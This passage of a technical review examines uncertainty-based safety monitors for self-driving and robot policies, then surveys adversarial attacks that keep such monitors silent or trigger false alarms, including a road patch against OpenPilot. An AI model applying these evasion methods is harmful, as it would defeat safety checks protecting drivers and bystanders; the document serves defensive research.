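*From Awareness to Intent* (Wang, He and colleagues, 2026) studied what happens when no alarm sounds. It cites earlier experiments in which drivers busy with another task responded more slowly after lane keeping failed without warning, and in which drivers braked later than when driving manually. A driver also gets no warning when the weight samples agree on a wrong action.

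Wang's team put 48 drivers in a simulator and exposed each to six such failures, such as a pedestrian stepping out from behind a parked vehicle. Some drivers had no extra display. Others saw boxes around the objects the car had detected, the car's planned path, or both. A missing box around a pedestrian, or a planned path running through one, could reveal the failure. The boxes improved drivers' situational awareness the most, and the planned path increased their trust the most. The analysis suggests that the displays improved takeovers mainly by raising awareness.

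The study supports showing drivers what the car has detected before an emergency, instead of relying on the alarm alone. The team left out numerical confidence scores to avoid overloading the drivers, so the study does not show whether displaying uncertainty would help. All the drivers were between 23 and 42 and owned or were familiar with cars that had such systems, so older or less experienced drivers might respond differently.

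### An alarm that flickers

Uncertainty can jump on a single frame and drop on the next. A car that braked and released at every jump would be uncomfortable and possibly dangerous. SelfOracle reduces false alarms from these jumps by averaging the last few readings before comparing them with the threshold. With the threshold of 0.065 and a normal reading of 0.04, one frame at 0.20 raises a ten-frame average only to 0.056, so no alarm sounds.

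Averaging delays the alarm. If the reading rises to 0.08 and stays there, the ten-frame average passes the threshold on the seventh frame instead of the first. At ten frames per second, that is a delay of 0.6 seconds, in which a car at 30 miles per hour travels 8 metres. The engineer also has to apply the same averaging to the normal runs before taking the window maxima, because smoothing lowers the peaks and a threshold fitted to unsmoothed readings would be too high.

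Another common remedy is to use two thresholds. The response starts when the reading passes the upper threshold and ends only when it has stayed below the lower one for some time. When Stocco and colleagues evaluated SelfOracle, an alarm started a recovery period of more than five seconds, during which further alarms had no effect.

Abouelazm and colleagues tested minimum durations during training. When the network was uncertain, an expert controller took over for a fixed number of steps, and the network then had to drive for a fixed number of steps before the expert could take over again. With five steps for each, the trained network succeeded in 73.5% of test drives, compared with 67.3% when both lasted one step. The expert was absent from the test drives, so these results concern learning. On the road, a minimum duration for the fallback is sensible, but the car should ignore new alarms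 only while the fallback is still in control.

### Uncertainty inside the planner

A controller that plans ahead can use uncertainty before it reaches an alarm level. The simplest way is to add it to the cost of each candidate action $u$:

$$\text{total cost}(u) = \text{expected cost}(u) + \kappa\, V(u)$$

Here $V(u)$ is the between-sample variance of the predicted result, and $\kappa$ sets how strongly the controller avoids uncertain options. A car might take a slightly longer route around a patch of road where its model's predictions are uncertain. But a large enough gain in speed can outweigh any finite penalty, so some planners treat uncertainty as a constraint instead.

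Boca de Giuli, La Bella and colleagues (2026), in *Goal-oriented safe active learning for predictive control using Bayesian recurrent neural networks*, put a distribution on the last layer of a network that predicts how a heating system will behave. If the prediction is $\mu$ and the uncertainty margin is $w$, the planner accepts only plans that satisfy

$$y_{\min} \le \mu - w \quad\text{and}\quad \mu + w \le y_{\max} .$$

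With an upper limit of 80 degrees and a margin of 3, the planner keeps the predicted temperature at or below 77. The controller also gathers data that narrow the margin, and it stops exploring once further knowledge would hardly reduce costs. In a simulated district heating network, it stayed within all the limits at a cost comparable to that of a controller with full knowledge of the system. The method assumes that the earlier layers are correct, so its margin does not cover errors in the features.

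Ezeji, Ziegltrum and colleagues (2025), in *BC-MPPI*, use a softer rule for a drone. Their planner simulates hundreds of random trajectories and averages them, giving low-cost ones more weight. A Bayesian network predicts how far each trajectory will overstep a safety limit, with mean $\mu$ and standard deviation $\sigma$, where a negative value means that the trajectory is safe. The planner multiplies the trajectory's weight by the probability that it respects the limit:

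$$P(\text{safe}) = \Phi\!\left(-\frac{\mu}{\sigma}\right)$$

$\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution. For a predicted margin of 1 ($\mu = -1$), the factor is 0.98 if $\sigma$ is 0.5 and 0.69 if $\sigma$ is 2.

As $\sigma$ grows, this factor approaches 0.5, so uncertainty about one limit can at most halve the weight of a trajectory that the network predicts to be safe. The paper wrongly describes the factor as exponentially reducing the weight of highly uncertain trajectories. Greater uncertainty actually raises the weight of a trajectory predicted to be unsafe. With $\mu = 1$, the factor rises from 0.02 at $\sigma = 0.5$ to 0.40 at $\sigma = 4$. Because the planner uses only relative weights, the factor also has no effect if all trajectories are equally uncertain, so the planner would fly on as usual through a wholly unfamiliar scene. Ezeji's group propose handing over to a simpler,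 verified mode when the probability falls below a fixed bound. This would solve the problem, but their experiments did not include it.

In simulation, the drone had fewer collisions than one using the standard planner in the most complex scenarios, though it updated its commands less often. It is unclear how much the Bayesian network contributed, because on new data it explained only 8% of the variation in the violations it was supposed to predict. The benefit of Bayesian methods is also unclear in other planners of this kind. Karacelik (2025) reviewed this work in *Integrating Bayesian methods with neural network–based model predictive control* and found scattered gains, inconsistent baselines and little analysis of reliability. An engineer who adds uncertainty estimates to a planner should therefore compare it with the same planner using a fixed safety margin, which needs no weight samples.

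## Testing whether the measures predict crashes and task failures

An uncertainty alarm is useful if it sounds before failures and rarely at other times. Researchers have tested this on steering networks that leave a simulated road and on robot arms that fail a task. Many report the area under the ROC curve (AUC), which is the probability that a reading from a failure case is higher than one from a normal case. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than chance, and an AUC of 1 means some threshold separates the two groups perfectly.

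### A simulated car at 15 miles per hour

In a 2018 study, Michelmore and colleagues built two versions of PilotNet for the Udacity driving simulator, one that outputs a single steering angle and one that sorts steering into 200 bins. They collected 24,496 images from the front camera and held back a fifth of them for testing. The car drove at about 15 miles per hour, and the networks ran 128 dropout passes per image. The network with bins averaged up to one crash per lap, and the single-angle network averaged two.

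For the first test, the team took 200 random test images and drew the predicted steering angle on each as a straight line covering roughly three seconds of driving. They labelled a prediction unsafe if the line left the road. Mutual information from the network with bins had an AUC of 0.77, compared with 0.64 for predictive variance from the other network. At a threshold of 0.612, mutual information flagged 81% of the unsafe predictions and 28% of the safe ones.

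These figures do not show that mutual information is the better measure, because the two networks also made different steering mistakes. A fair comparison would have computed both measures from the same 128 passes of the network with bins. The sample is also small. If 40 of the 200 images were unsafe, each AUC would have a standard error of about 0.05, and the gap between them would be just under two standard errors. The straight line is a rough criterion too, since a car that holds a constant steering angle drives along a curve.

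In the second test, the team let the simulated car drive until it crashed, then compared readings from the preceding seconds with readings from normal driving. Mutual information was most informative three seconds before a crash, which is 20 metres at that speed. With a threshold of 0.501, it detected 73% of the coming crashes but also gave false alarms at 28% of normal moments. The team chose its thresholds on the same data it used to report the detection rates, so the rates are somewhat optimistic.

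The study lists warning times for the first five crashes:

| Crash | Threshold first passed | Clearest peak |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.5 seconds before | 3.0 seconds before |
| 2 | 7.5 seconds before | 5.2 seconds before |
| 3 | 7.0 seconds before | 2.7 seconds before |
| 4 | 6.5 seconds before | 1.2 seconds before |
| 5 | 6.7 seconds before | 4.5 seconds before |

A seven-second warning would leave plenty of time to stop, but the false-positive rate makes these warning times hard to interpret. If every second of normal driving had an independent 28% chance of passing the threshold, 90% of seven-second stretches would contain at least one alarm, whether or not a crash followed. Neighbouring seconds have similar readings, so the real share is probably lower, but the study doesn't measure it. The peaks are less useful to a controller than they seem, because software can recognise a peak only after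 the reading has fallen. By that point in the fourth crash, the car was less than 8 metres from impact.

### When crashes are rare

Suppose one moment in 1,000 comes three seconds before a crash. Out of a million moments, 1,000 precede a crash, and the alarm sounds at 730 of them. It also sounds at 28% of the other 999,000, which is 279,720 false alarms. The share of alarms that are right is

$$\frac{730}{730 + 279{,}720} = 0.26\% ,$$

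or about one in 384. The alarm would be on for nearly 17 minutes of every hour.

The alarm is informative, since the probability of a crash is 0.26% after an alarm, compared with 0.1% overall. But for half the alarms to be correct at the same detection rate, the false-positive rate would have to fall from 28% to 0.073%.

One crash per 1,000 moments is also a very high rate. If each moment lasts half a second, the car crashes about every eight minutes. For a car that crashes once in 100 hours, only about one alarm in 280,000 would be correct. An alarm can therefore have a good AUC in a test with many staged failures and still be unusable on a road.

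### 265 failures in the same simulator

Grewal and colleagues ran a much larger test with recorded laps from the Udacity simulator, in which the car drove at 30 miles per hour and left the road 265 times. One set of laps had extreme conditions, such as snow at night. Another had milder rain, fog and snow without large changes in light. The third had sunny weather, but the steering networks had deliberate faults, such as inadequate training.

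The team measured uncertainty as the variance of the steering outputs from either dropout or an ensemble. It compared these measures with two monitors that don't use weight samples: SelfOracle, the image-reconstruction monitor, and ThirdEye, which maps the image regions that influence the steering and treats unusual maps as a warning.

The main score combines precision $P$, the share of alarms that are right, with recall $R$, the share of failures that the alarm detects:

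$$F_3 = \frac{10\,P\,R}{9P + R}$$

It gives recall much more weight, because missing a failure is usually worse than raising a false alarm. The table shows percentages averaged over windows one, two and three seconds before a failure.

| Monitor | $F_3$, extreme weather | $F_3$, moderate weather | $F_3$, faulty networks | Average $F_3$ | Average precision | Average recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
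| Dropout, 32 passes | 71 | 67 | 90 | 76 | 37 | 92 |
| Ensemble of 5 | 87 | 89 | 93 | 90 | 78 | 94 |
| Ensemble of 50 | 100 | 90 | 93 | 94 | 96 | 94 |
| SelfOracle | 92 | 76 | 57 | 75 | 60 | 79 |
| ThirdEye | 66 | 47 | 84 | 66 | 24 | 88 |

More dropout passes did not help; the average was 73 with 64 passes and 74 with 128. The difference between dropout and SelfOracle was not statistically significant. Dropout detected more failures, but nearly two-thirds of its alarms were false.

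SelfOracle beat the ensemble of five in extreme weather, where the images looked abnormal, but did poorly when a faulty network drove in sunshine. ThirdEye did better with faulty networks than in bad weather. Only the ensembles did well in all three sets, which is the best evidence in their favour.

The ensembles were weakest at early warning in moderate weather. The ensemble of five detected every failure in the last second before it happened and 97% at two seconds, but only 70% at three seconds. The ensemble of 50 also detected only 70% at three seconds, so the problem was not a shortage of samples. In extreme weather, the ensembles detected every failure at all three lead times. This is probably because images in heavy snow are unfamiliar throughout the lap, whereas in light rain the measured uncertainty rises only once the car starts to drift. At this speed, a warning one second ahead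 comes too late to stop, because it leaves 13 metres and even firm braking takes 15.

These scores are optimistic because the team reported each method at the best of five false-alarm levels. If all five levels were equally good and their measured scores varied independently with a standard deviation of 3 points, the highest score would overstate the method's performance by 3.5 points on average. The choice of level mattered most for dropout, which did well only at the two most permissive levels, so someone who had set a stricter dropout alarm beforehand would have had worse results. The ensembles did well at every level, and choosing the best one is unlikely to explain their lead of at least 15 points over SelfOracle.

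A second problem is that the uncertainty readings came from different networks than the ones that drove the car off the road. The laps were recorded in an earlier study, while the dropout and ensemble networks were newly trained. This matters most for the faulty networks, because a well-trained ensemble scored images from a car that another network was steering badly. The test therefore doesn't show how an ensemble reacts to a training fault that all its members share.

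### Why variance did better in 2024 than in 2018

Differences between the networks are not the main reason, because both studies used versions of NVIDIA's steering network in the same simulator, and the best dropout rate in 2024 was 5%, the same rate Michelmore and colleagues had used. The large constant in the 2018 variance formula isn't responsible either, because adding the same number to every reading leaves the AUC unchanged.

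The tests were very different. The 200 images in the 2018 test came from the same pool as the training images, so the unsafe predictions were mistakes in familiar conditions, where weight samples often agree. In the 2024 test, the thresholds came from sunny laps, and two of the three sets of failures happened in weather that was missing from the training data. Distinguishing fog from sunshine is much easier than distinguishing a good steering angle from a bad one on the same road. The 2024 monitors also used the highest reading in a window, so one brief rise could trigger an alarm, while the 2018 test used a single image for each prediction.

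The scores are not comparable either. A constant alarm has a recall of 100%, and its precision equals the share of windows that precede a failure. If that share were one in four, its $F_3$ would be 77, slightly better than dropout's 76. If the share were one in two, its $F_3$ would be 91. Its AUC would be 0.5 in both cases. Grewal's team did not include a constant alarm as a baseline, so dropout's score may be no better than the AUC of 0.64 from 2018.

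The ensembles' result is more convincing because their precision was also high. It supports using variance to detect a change in conditions. It is weaker evidence that variance can detect mistakes in familiar conditions, because the ensemble was not driving during the test's only failures in sunny weather.

### Disagreement between robot policies

Newer studies test vision-language-action models, which fail by dropping an object or missing a target rather than leaving a road. Many of these models generate actions by flow matching, which starts with random numbers and shifts them in small steps until they form a sequence of actions. At each stage $s$, which runs from 0 to 1, the network computes a velocity $u_s$ that gives the direction and size of the next shift.

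Römer, Seeliger and colleagues (2026), in *Uncertainty Quantification for Flow-Based Generalist Robot Policies*, measure how much these velocities differ between two policies. They proved that, under mild conditions, the divergence between the policies' action distributions $p^1$ and $p^2$ is

$$\mathrm{KL}(p^1\,\|\,p^2) = \int_0^1 \frac{s}{1-s}\;\mathbb{E}\bigl[\,|u^1_s - u^2_s|^2\,\bigr]\,ds ,$$

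where the average runs over paths that the first policy generates. The factor $s/(1-s)$ gives more weight to late steps, when the action is nearly complete. Averaged over pairs of weight samples, this divergence is an upper bound on their mutual information. The score therefore approximates a familiar measure without computing probability densities, which would take far too long for such models.

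The team used only two weight samples, made by fine-tuning one pre-trained model twice with the data in a different order. It tested them on a simulated block-pushing task, simulated household tasks with altered scenes, and a real robot arm with unfamiliar objects, such as fruit, in the background. It set the threshold for each task using only successful runs, 20 in simulation and 10 on the real robot.

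The score averaged 72% balanced accuracy, which is the mean of the share of failures detected and the share of successes without an alarm. It reached 79% on the altered household tasks, 73% on the real robot and 64% on block-pushing. The best alternative method, a detector of unfamiliar images, averaged 64%.

Disagreement did better because it raised fewer false alarms. It stayed below the threshold in 81% of successful runs, compared with 58% for the rival. Together with the balanced accuracies, these rates imply that disagreement detected about 63% of failures and the rival about 70%. If a robot fails in one run out of 20, roughly 15% of the disagreement alarms and 8% of the rival's alarms would be correct.

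On the real robot, using four policies instead of two raised the balanced accuracy from 73% to 78% but nearly tripled the extra computing time. Replacing the second policy with a randomly altered copy of the first lowered the accuracy to 68%.

Lee and Har tested random changes to the weights on a larger scale. They ran a robot model 6,000 times in 12 sets of household scenes, altered by moving the objects or by changing the surroundings or the objects' appearance. The original model steered the arm, and they compared it with four altered copies. They set the threshold using 50 successful runs of each family of tasks in familiar scenes and kept it fixed for the altered scenes.

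The average AUC was 0.87, compared with 0.81 for repeated runs of the unaltered model. In one failure, the robot picked up a bowl and put it down where the plate had been during training, although the plate was now somewhere else. The disagreement passed the threshold before the task failed. But the AUC was only 0.64 in one set with moved objects, where the robot failed 79% of the time and an alarm was most needed.

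This method needs no extra training, but the size of the random changes needs careful tuning. The best setting was 0.6 in simulation and 0.1 on a real robot. At 0.3, the AUC on the real robot's tuning runs was 0.40, which is worse than guessing. Lee and Har chose the size using runs with known outcomes, including 10 failures on the real robot, so the score depended on failure data even though the threshold did not.

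### Comparison with rival monitors

Disagreement did not always do best:

| Test | Measure | Disagreement | Best rival shown in the study |
|---|---|---|---|
| Römer and colleagues, all tests | Balanced accuracy | 72% | 64%, unfamiliar images |
| Lee and Har, 12 simulated sets | AUC | 0.87 | 0.84, action entropy |
| Lee and Har, real robot | AUC | 0.86 | 0.95, unfamiliar features |
| Keller and colleagues, standard starting positions | AUC | 0.55 | 0.61, distance from training data |
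| Keller and colleagues, altered inputs | AUC | 0.75 | 0.79, distance from training data |

Action entropy measures the spread of several actions generated by one fixed model. It uses no weight samples, but it had a higher AUC than disagreement in six of Lee and Har's 12 sets, including all three with long tasks. It is a good measure to try first for a team that already generates several actions per step, because computing it then takes almost no extra computation.

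In the real-robot test, Lee and Har fine-tuned a model on 50 demonstrations with a green cup, then gave it a black one. A detector of unfamiliar features predicted the failures best, but part of its lead may be chance because there were only 20 failures and 30 successes. By contrast, Römer and colleagues found that similar detectors, which they compared with their own method, raised many false alarms. Such detectors predict failures well when the unfamiliar feature causes them, but badly when the feature is harmless, such as a piece of fruit in the background.

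Keller and colleagues found that differences in training data explain part of disagreement's success. They averaged the two-policy score for each of ten long household tasks and compared the averages with the robot's success rates. The rank correlation was 0.75, with the sign reversed so that higher is better. The number of training demonstrations for each task reached 0.82. The score had mostly identified which tasks were in the training data. That is useful when nobody has such a count, as with a new task, but it is much easier than predicting which attempt at a familiar task will fail.

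On that harder problem, disagreement predicted outcomes only slightly better than chance, with an AUC of 0.55. This was partly because 44% of the variation in outcomes came from differences between repeated runs from the same starting position, which no score computed before the run can predict. The AUC rose to 0.75 when the team deliberately altered the inputs, for example by blacking out a camera or rewording the instruction.

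Some alterations still hardly affected the disagreement score. When the robot's reported hand position was wrong by 3 centimetres, the score distinguished altered inputs from normal ones with an AUC of only 0.62. A distance score that used only the robot's own position readings separated them perfectly. A separate check of this kind on each sensor seems well worth adding for a robot arm near people.

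*Deployment-Time Reliability of Learned Robot Policies* (Agia, 2026) describes action-consistency checks, which look for inconsistencies in a policy's behaviour over time. A robot typically plans a sequence of actions, carries out part of it and plans again, so consecutive plans overlap. If the overlapping parts differ sharply, the robot may be about to fail. The check requires no failure data and no second policy. Agia combines it with a vision-language model that checks whether the robot is making progress on the task, because a robot can also fail while following a consistent plan.

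In the only direct comparison among these studies, disagreement performed best. On Römer's real robot, even the version of this measure with one randomly altered copy beat both the consistency check and action entropy by at least 14 percentage points.

Learned failure detectors are probably stronger competitors. *ReAP* (Liu, Qing and colleagues, 2026) trained one on successful and failed runs. The training data only recorded how each run ended, so every image from a successful run received a risk of 0, while the risk in a failed run rose steadily from 0 at the start to 1 at the end. A second network predicts how the scene will change if the robot carries out its planned actions, and the detector estimates the risk of that predicted scene as well. The alarm sounds if either the current or the predicted risk is too high.

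Across four simulated settings, the combined detector had an average balanced accuracy of 80%, but in three of them a monitor that responds at least partly to unfamiliar inputs scored higher. The consistency check ran in three of the four settings and reached between 51% and 58%. On three real tasks, the learned detector also averaged 80%, compared with 63% for the consistency check. When the robot folded cloth, however, an older learned detector did better on a score that also rewards early alarms.

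Liu and colleagues did not test a monitor based on weight samples, so their results cannot show whether a learned detector works better than measuring disagreement between samples. A learned detector has an advantage on failures like those in its training data, and it needs little computing time. But someone first has to collect those failures, which can damage a robot. The test runs in the study also came from the same policies and settings as the training runs. Disagreement makes more sense for failures that nobody has recorded.

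### How to judge a test

The most relevant result is how many failures occur with the alarm on compared with off, but none of the tests in this section measured that. The simulated car in 2018 drove on until it crashed, the 2024 study replayed recorded laps, and Liu's team logged alarms on a real robot without letting them affect its movements. Such tests cannot reveal failures caused by the response to an alarm. The 2019 obstacle test of the three-level warning scheme did measure the effect on safety.

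The failures used for testing should differ in kind from those used for tuning. A team that tunes its settings on changes in lighting should test them on something like moved objects. Lee and Har came close to this in simulation by choosing the size of the random changes on standard scenes and using that value for all 12 altered sets. A learned detector needs a stricter test, with no examples of the tested failure type in its training data.

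The threshold also has to be fixed before the test. A high AUC only means a good threshold exists, not that anyone could have found it in advance. In one of Lee and Har's sets with altered objects, action entropy had an AUC of 0.85, but its balanced accuracy was only 54% with the threshold from familiar scenes.

Reports of warning time need the same care. Lee and Har averaged it over detected failures only. They left out results where a monitor detected fewer than 40% of failures or stayed silent in fewer than 40% of successful runs. Even so, a monitor that detected only half the failures, but detected them very early, would get an excellent average. Liu's team avoided this by counting a missed failure as an alarm at the end of the run. An early average can still be misleading, however. One monitor in their comparison raised the alarm after 16% of a failed run on average, but its balanced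 accuracy was 53% because it also raised the alarm on many successful runs. It is more useful to report the share of failures detected while the machine still has time to stop, alongside the number of false alarms per hour.

A test with only a few failures can miss a serious weakness in an alarm. If the alarm detects all 20 failures in a test, its true miss rate could still be as high as 14% (the upper limit of a one-sided 95% confidence interval). Failures from the same lap or starting position provide even less evidence because they are likely to be similar. Keller and colleagues recommend repeating runs from the same start to measure how much of the outcome is due to chance.

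Finally, the comparison should include baselines that contain no information about uncertainty, such as a constant alarm and a count of training demonstrations. Robot tests also need a baseline for elapsed time. Successful runs end when the task is done, while many failed ones continue until the time limit, which gives their readings more chances to reach a high maximum. On Lee and Har's real robot, the limit was 35 planning steps. If successful runs took 20 steps and the readings were pure independent noise, a failed run of full length would have the higher maximum with probability

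$$\frac{35}{35+20} = 64\% .$$

A monitor that measured nothing would then have an AUC of 0.64, the same as predictive variance had in the 2018 driving study. Comparing readings over equal lengths of time removes this advantage.

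## Inputs chosen by an attacker

An adversarial input is one that somebody has altered to make a network fail, often so slightly that a person would not notice. Snow and fog also cause failures, but nobody designs them to avoid detection. If an attacker knows that a car brakes when the predictions from its weight samples disagree, they can search for an input on which the samples all give the same wrong prediction.

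A low uncertainty reading loses its value as evidence when an attacker can choose inputs that keep it low. Suppose an alarm for high uncertainty stays silent on 99% of familiar frames and 20% of unfamiliar ones. Silence is about five times as likely on a familiar frame, so it is fairly good evidence that the frame is familiar. If an attacker can keep the alarm silent on 98% of altered frames, silence is almost equally likely with and without an attack. Test drives do not reveal this weakness, because nobody chose their frames to defeat the alarm.

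### The early hope of catching attacks

Between 2017 and 2019, several groups expected attacks to raise uncertainty, which would make them detectable. Natural images fill only a tiny part of the space of possible pixel values. An artificial change should move an image out of that part, to where no training data constrain the sampled weights to give similar predictions. Sheikholeslami and colleagues built their detector on this premise and tested it on CIFAR-10 and photographs of cats and dogs.

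In *Adversarial Phenomenon in the Eyes of Bayesian Deep Learning*, Rawat, Wistuba and Nicolae (2017) trained four kinds of Bayesian network on MNIST, a standard set of handwritten digits. They altered the test digits with a simple one-step attack. Accuracy dropped quickly, but mutual information, predictive entropy and the variation ratio all rose. Random noise had a similar effect on the three measures, which suggested that the networks responded to altered digits much as they did to unfamiliar images. Smith and Gal tested a larger dropout network on photographs of cats and dogs, using stronger attacks. They reported that mutual information in particular might help detect the altered photographs.

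Evidence against this hope already existed. In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected*, Carlini and Wagner (2017) examined a detector that flags a digit when the variance across dropout passes exceeds 0.02. It gave false alarms on fewer than 1% of normal digits. It caught 96% of the digits altered by two older attacks and 75% of those altered by a stronger attack. An attack that Carlini and Wagner designed for this detector succeeded 98% of the time.

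*Adversarial Attacks Against Uncertainty Quantification* (Ledda, Angioni and colleagues, 2023) describes how the variance changes during such an attack. As the image moves from the correct class towards a wrong one, the variance first rises because only some weight samples have switched to the wrong answer. It falls again once the wrong class dominates in all of them. A weak attack that stops near the boundary leaves the samples divided, which probably explains much of the early success.

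An attacker who only wants to keep the uncertainty alarm from going off has an easier task. If a car is already steering wrongly on an unfamiliar road, the attacker can leave the steering prediction unchanged and make the samples agree more closely on it. Ledda's group found that attacks of this kind changed the uncertainty more effectively than attacks that also had to cause a wrong prediction.

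### Wrong answers with low uncertainty

In *The Limitations of Model Uncertainty in Adversarial Settings*, Grosse, Smith and colleagues (2018) looked for altered inputs that a model misclassifies with 95% confidence and no more uncertainty than it had about the original inputs. They used five two-class tasks, which were filtering spam, telling apart two pairs of digits, and telling apart two pairs of clothing items. They ran the search on a Gaussian process classifier, a smoother Bayesian model, because the uncertainty of a Bayesian neural network changes too erratically to search easily.

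The search always succeeded, although the confidence was often just short of the target, at about 94.8%. The average change per feature ranged from 0.008 for spam to 0.194 for trousers and ankle boots. For the digits 3 and 8, keeping the uncertainty low required almost no extra change. The average was 0.030 with the limit on uncertainty and 0.029 without it.

Grosse's group then gave the same inputs to a Bayesian neural network that had not been used in the search. This network misclassified many of them with high confidence and low uncertainty. When the inputs came from a standard attack on an ordinary network, its uncertainty was high on most of the errors. An attacker may therefore not need access to the network inside the car, although these experiments used two-class tasks, which are far simpler than driving.

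In *Evasion Attacks Against Bayesian Predictive Models*, Arce, Naveiro and Ríos Insua (2025) targeted the gap in predictive entropy between familiar and unfamiliar images. They trained a Bayesian network with two hidden layers of ten units on MNIST digits and used images of the letters A to J as unfamiliar inputs. Before the attack, the letters had clearly higher entropy than the digits. The attack could change each image by up to 0.5, measured as the square root of the summed squared pixel changes. If pixel values run from 0 to 1, spreading that change evenly over all 784 pixels shifts each one by less than 2% of the brightness range.

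At this strength, the entropy gap almost disappeared. The team also simulated a filter that takes an equal mixture of digits and letters and keeps only the images with the lowest entropy. Without an attack, it kept mostly digits and the network classified them accurately. With the attack, accuracy dropped sharply no matter how many images the filter kept. The network was tiny, so this experiment alone is weak evidence about larger ones.

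Feng, Rudner and colleagues (2024), in *Attacking Bayes*, ran the broadest test, on networks of up to 18 layers. They mixed equal numbers of normal and altered images, rejected the most uncertain ones first, and averaged the accuracy on the remainder over all rejection rates. If the network gets every normal image right and every altered one wrong, a perfect detector scores 87.5, random rejection scores 50, and a detector that rejects all the normal images first scores 12.5. For MNIST and a four-layer network, the scores were:

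| Method | One-step attack | Stronger attack on the prediction | Attack on prediction and uncertainty | Unfamiliar images altered to look certain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hamiltonian Monte Carlo | 87 | 63 | 60 | 47 |
| Monte Carlo dropout | 83 | 25 | 27 | 20 |
| Mean-field variational inference | 75 | 35 | 20 | 18 |
| Function-space variational inference | 89 | 39 | 18 | 15 |

(The last method fits a distribution over the network's outputs instead of its weights. Its first score exceeds 87.5 because the network still classified many of the altered images correctly. Unaltered unfamiliar images gave scores of about 84 with every method.)

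The first column shows why the early results looked good. Against the stronger attacks, three of the four methods did much worse than random rejection, even when the attack targeted only the prediction. Hamiltonian Monte Carlo performed best on digits, but on clothing images it scored 48 and 41 against the two stronger attacks. Feng's group could run it only on a network with about 100,000 weights, so how it behaves in larger networks is unknown.

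These attacks were strong because the attacker knew the whole model and could change each MNIST pixel by up to 30% of the brightness range. However, a limit of about 3% was enough on CIFAR-10, where the three methods tested scored between 20 and 23 against the stronger attacks.

Feng's group attacked predictive entropy and did not target mutual information separately. But mutual information cannot exceed predictive entropy, so an attack that pushes predictive entropy close to zero also prevents an alarm on mutual information from going off.

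Keeping the model secret helps only sometimes. *Evaluating the Robustness of Bayesian Neural Networks Against Different Types of Attacks* (Pang, Cheng and colleagues, 2021) found Bayesian networks much more robust than an ordinary network to attacks designed for the ordinary one. Arce and colleagues tested attackers with partial knowledge of a small network that rates wine. An attack on the average prediction worked almost as well when the attacker didn't know the network's architecture. In a simpler linear model, an attacker whose data and prior differed from the model's failed to raise the uncertainty at any attack strength.

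### False safety and false alarms

Ledda and colleagues distinguish attacks that lower a network's uncertainty from attacks that raise it. In the first kind, the car follows a wrong steering command at full speed because the fallback never starts. The second kind causes false alarms, even when every steering command is correct. The car brakes on a clear road or keeps calling the driver, who may eventually ignore the calls or switch the system off.

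Ledda's group tested only attacks that lower uncertainty, but attacks that raise it appear to be easier. In Arce's experiment, raising the entropy of digits took less effort than lowering the entropy of letters. This is plausible, since an attacker has to move a familiar image only to the nearest boundary between classes, but an unfamiliar one well inside a class.

*ConfGuard* (2026) found a similar imbalance in a network that predicts how many cycles a machine has left before it fails. Within the same limit on input changes, an attack could typically lower the prediction by 67 cycles but raise it by only 8.8. It was therefore much easier to make a healthy machine look close to failure than to hide a real fault.

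A lower threshold makes the alarm harder for an attacker to suppress but easier to trigger. If the system responds mildly to the alarm, such as by slowing down slightly, an attacker gains less from triggering it.

### From single images to a moving car

A steering network with 200 bins is an image classifier, so the mathematics of these attacks applies to it directly. However, an attacker outside the car usually cannot edit the camera's pixels and has to change something in the scene, such as a sign or the road surface. The change has to work from many distances and angles without triggering the alarm on any frame of the approach. But a steering error also changes the next image, so a brief attack can have lasting effects.

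*End-to-end Uncertainty-based Mitigation of Adversarial Attacks to Automated Lane Centering* (Jiao, Liang and colleagues, 2021) tested a defence in a closed-loop simulation of OpenPilot, an open-source driver-assistance system, with the car travelling at 20 metres per second (45 miles per hour). The attack was a patch on the road that looks like dirt to a human driver but can make OpenPilot steer the car out of its lane within a second.

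OpenPilot's confidence in the lane lines dropped as the car approached the patch, and the new system used this drop as its alarm. It then estimated the uncertainty of each lane line from 20 dropout passes and a learned noise variance, planned a path within more cautious lane boundaries, and braked. The original system drifted 0.8 to 1.2 metres sideways, enough to leave the lane, while the new one drifted 0.1 to 0.4 metres and stayed inside it. The new system reduced the drift by 55% to 91%, depending on the patch's position and design.

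This shows that uncertainty can help against an attacker who ignores it. The patch came from earlier work on the original OpenPilot, and nobody had optimised it to keep the lane confidence high or the dropout variance low. The defence also changed several other things, including adding a short memory that reuses the most confident of the last seven frames, so it is unclear how much the weight samples contributed. Because low confidence triggers maximum braking, a patch that only lowered the lane detector's confidence might stop traffic.

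Attacks on robot policies can cause both kinds of harm, even without an uncertainty alarm. *ActFovea* (2026) describes one attack, FreezeVLA, whose images make a robot stop acting for long periods. Another, SilentDrift, adds small, smooth errors that build up within a planned sequence of actions, so a monitor that checks each action separately could miss them.

Most robot tests keep the attack in place for the whole task. *Beyond Patch Removal* (2026) instead examines whether the robot can recover once the attack ends. It compares attacks with ordinary obstructions and with action errors of the same size, because a robot might fail to recover from any disturbance that lasts long enough. An alarm should be judged by whether it sounds while the robot can still recover.

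None of these closed-loop studies tested an attack designed to make weight samples agree. *On the Robustness of Adversarial Training Against Uncertainty Attacks* (2024) also notes that most earlier attacks on uncertainty targeted aleatoric estimates from single networks. The evidence that attackers can defeat an alarm based on disagreement between weight samples is therefore strong for still images but indirect for moving vehicles.

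### Whether averaging over weights protects the controller

Many attacks follow the gradient of the network's error with respect to the input, which gives the direction in which a small change does the most damage. Carbone, Laurenti and colleagues (2020), in *Robustness of Bayesian Neural Networks to Gradient-Based Attacks*, proved that in an idealised Bayesian network this gradient averages to zero:

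$$\mathbb{E}_{w \mid \mathcal{D}}\bigl[\nabla_x L(x, w)\bigr] = 0$$

Here $L(x,w)$ is the error on input $x$ with weights $w$. The proof treats natural images as a thin sheet in the space of all possible images. With unlimited data and a large enough network, every weight sample fits the whole sheet perfectly. The error is then constant along the sheet, so any remaining gradient is perpendicular to it. For each set of weights, another set fits the data equally well and has the opposite gradient. If the prior favours neither, the two have equal posterior probability and their gradients cancel when averaged.

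The result requires unlimited data, a very large and fully trained network, the true posterior and an uninformative prior. Carbone's group expected real networks to keep much of the protection. But even if these conditions held, the gradients from a handful of samples would not cancel completely. The average of $T$ independent gradients is typically $1/\sqrt{T}$ times as large as a single gradient, so about 45% remains with five samples and 9% with 128. A zero gradient at the original image also doesn't rule out a harmful image nearby, and some attacks don't use gradients.

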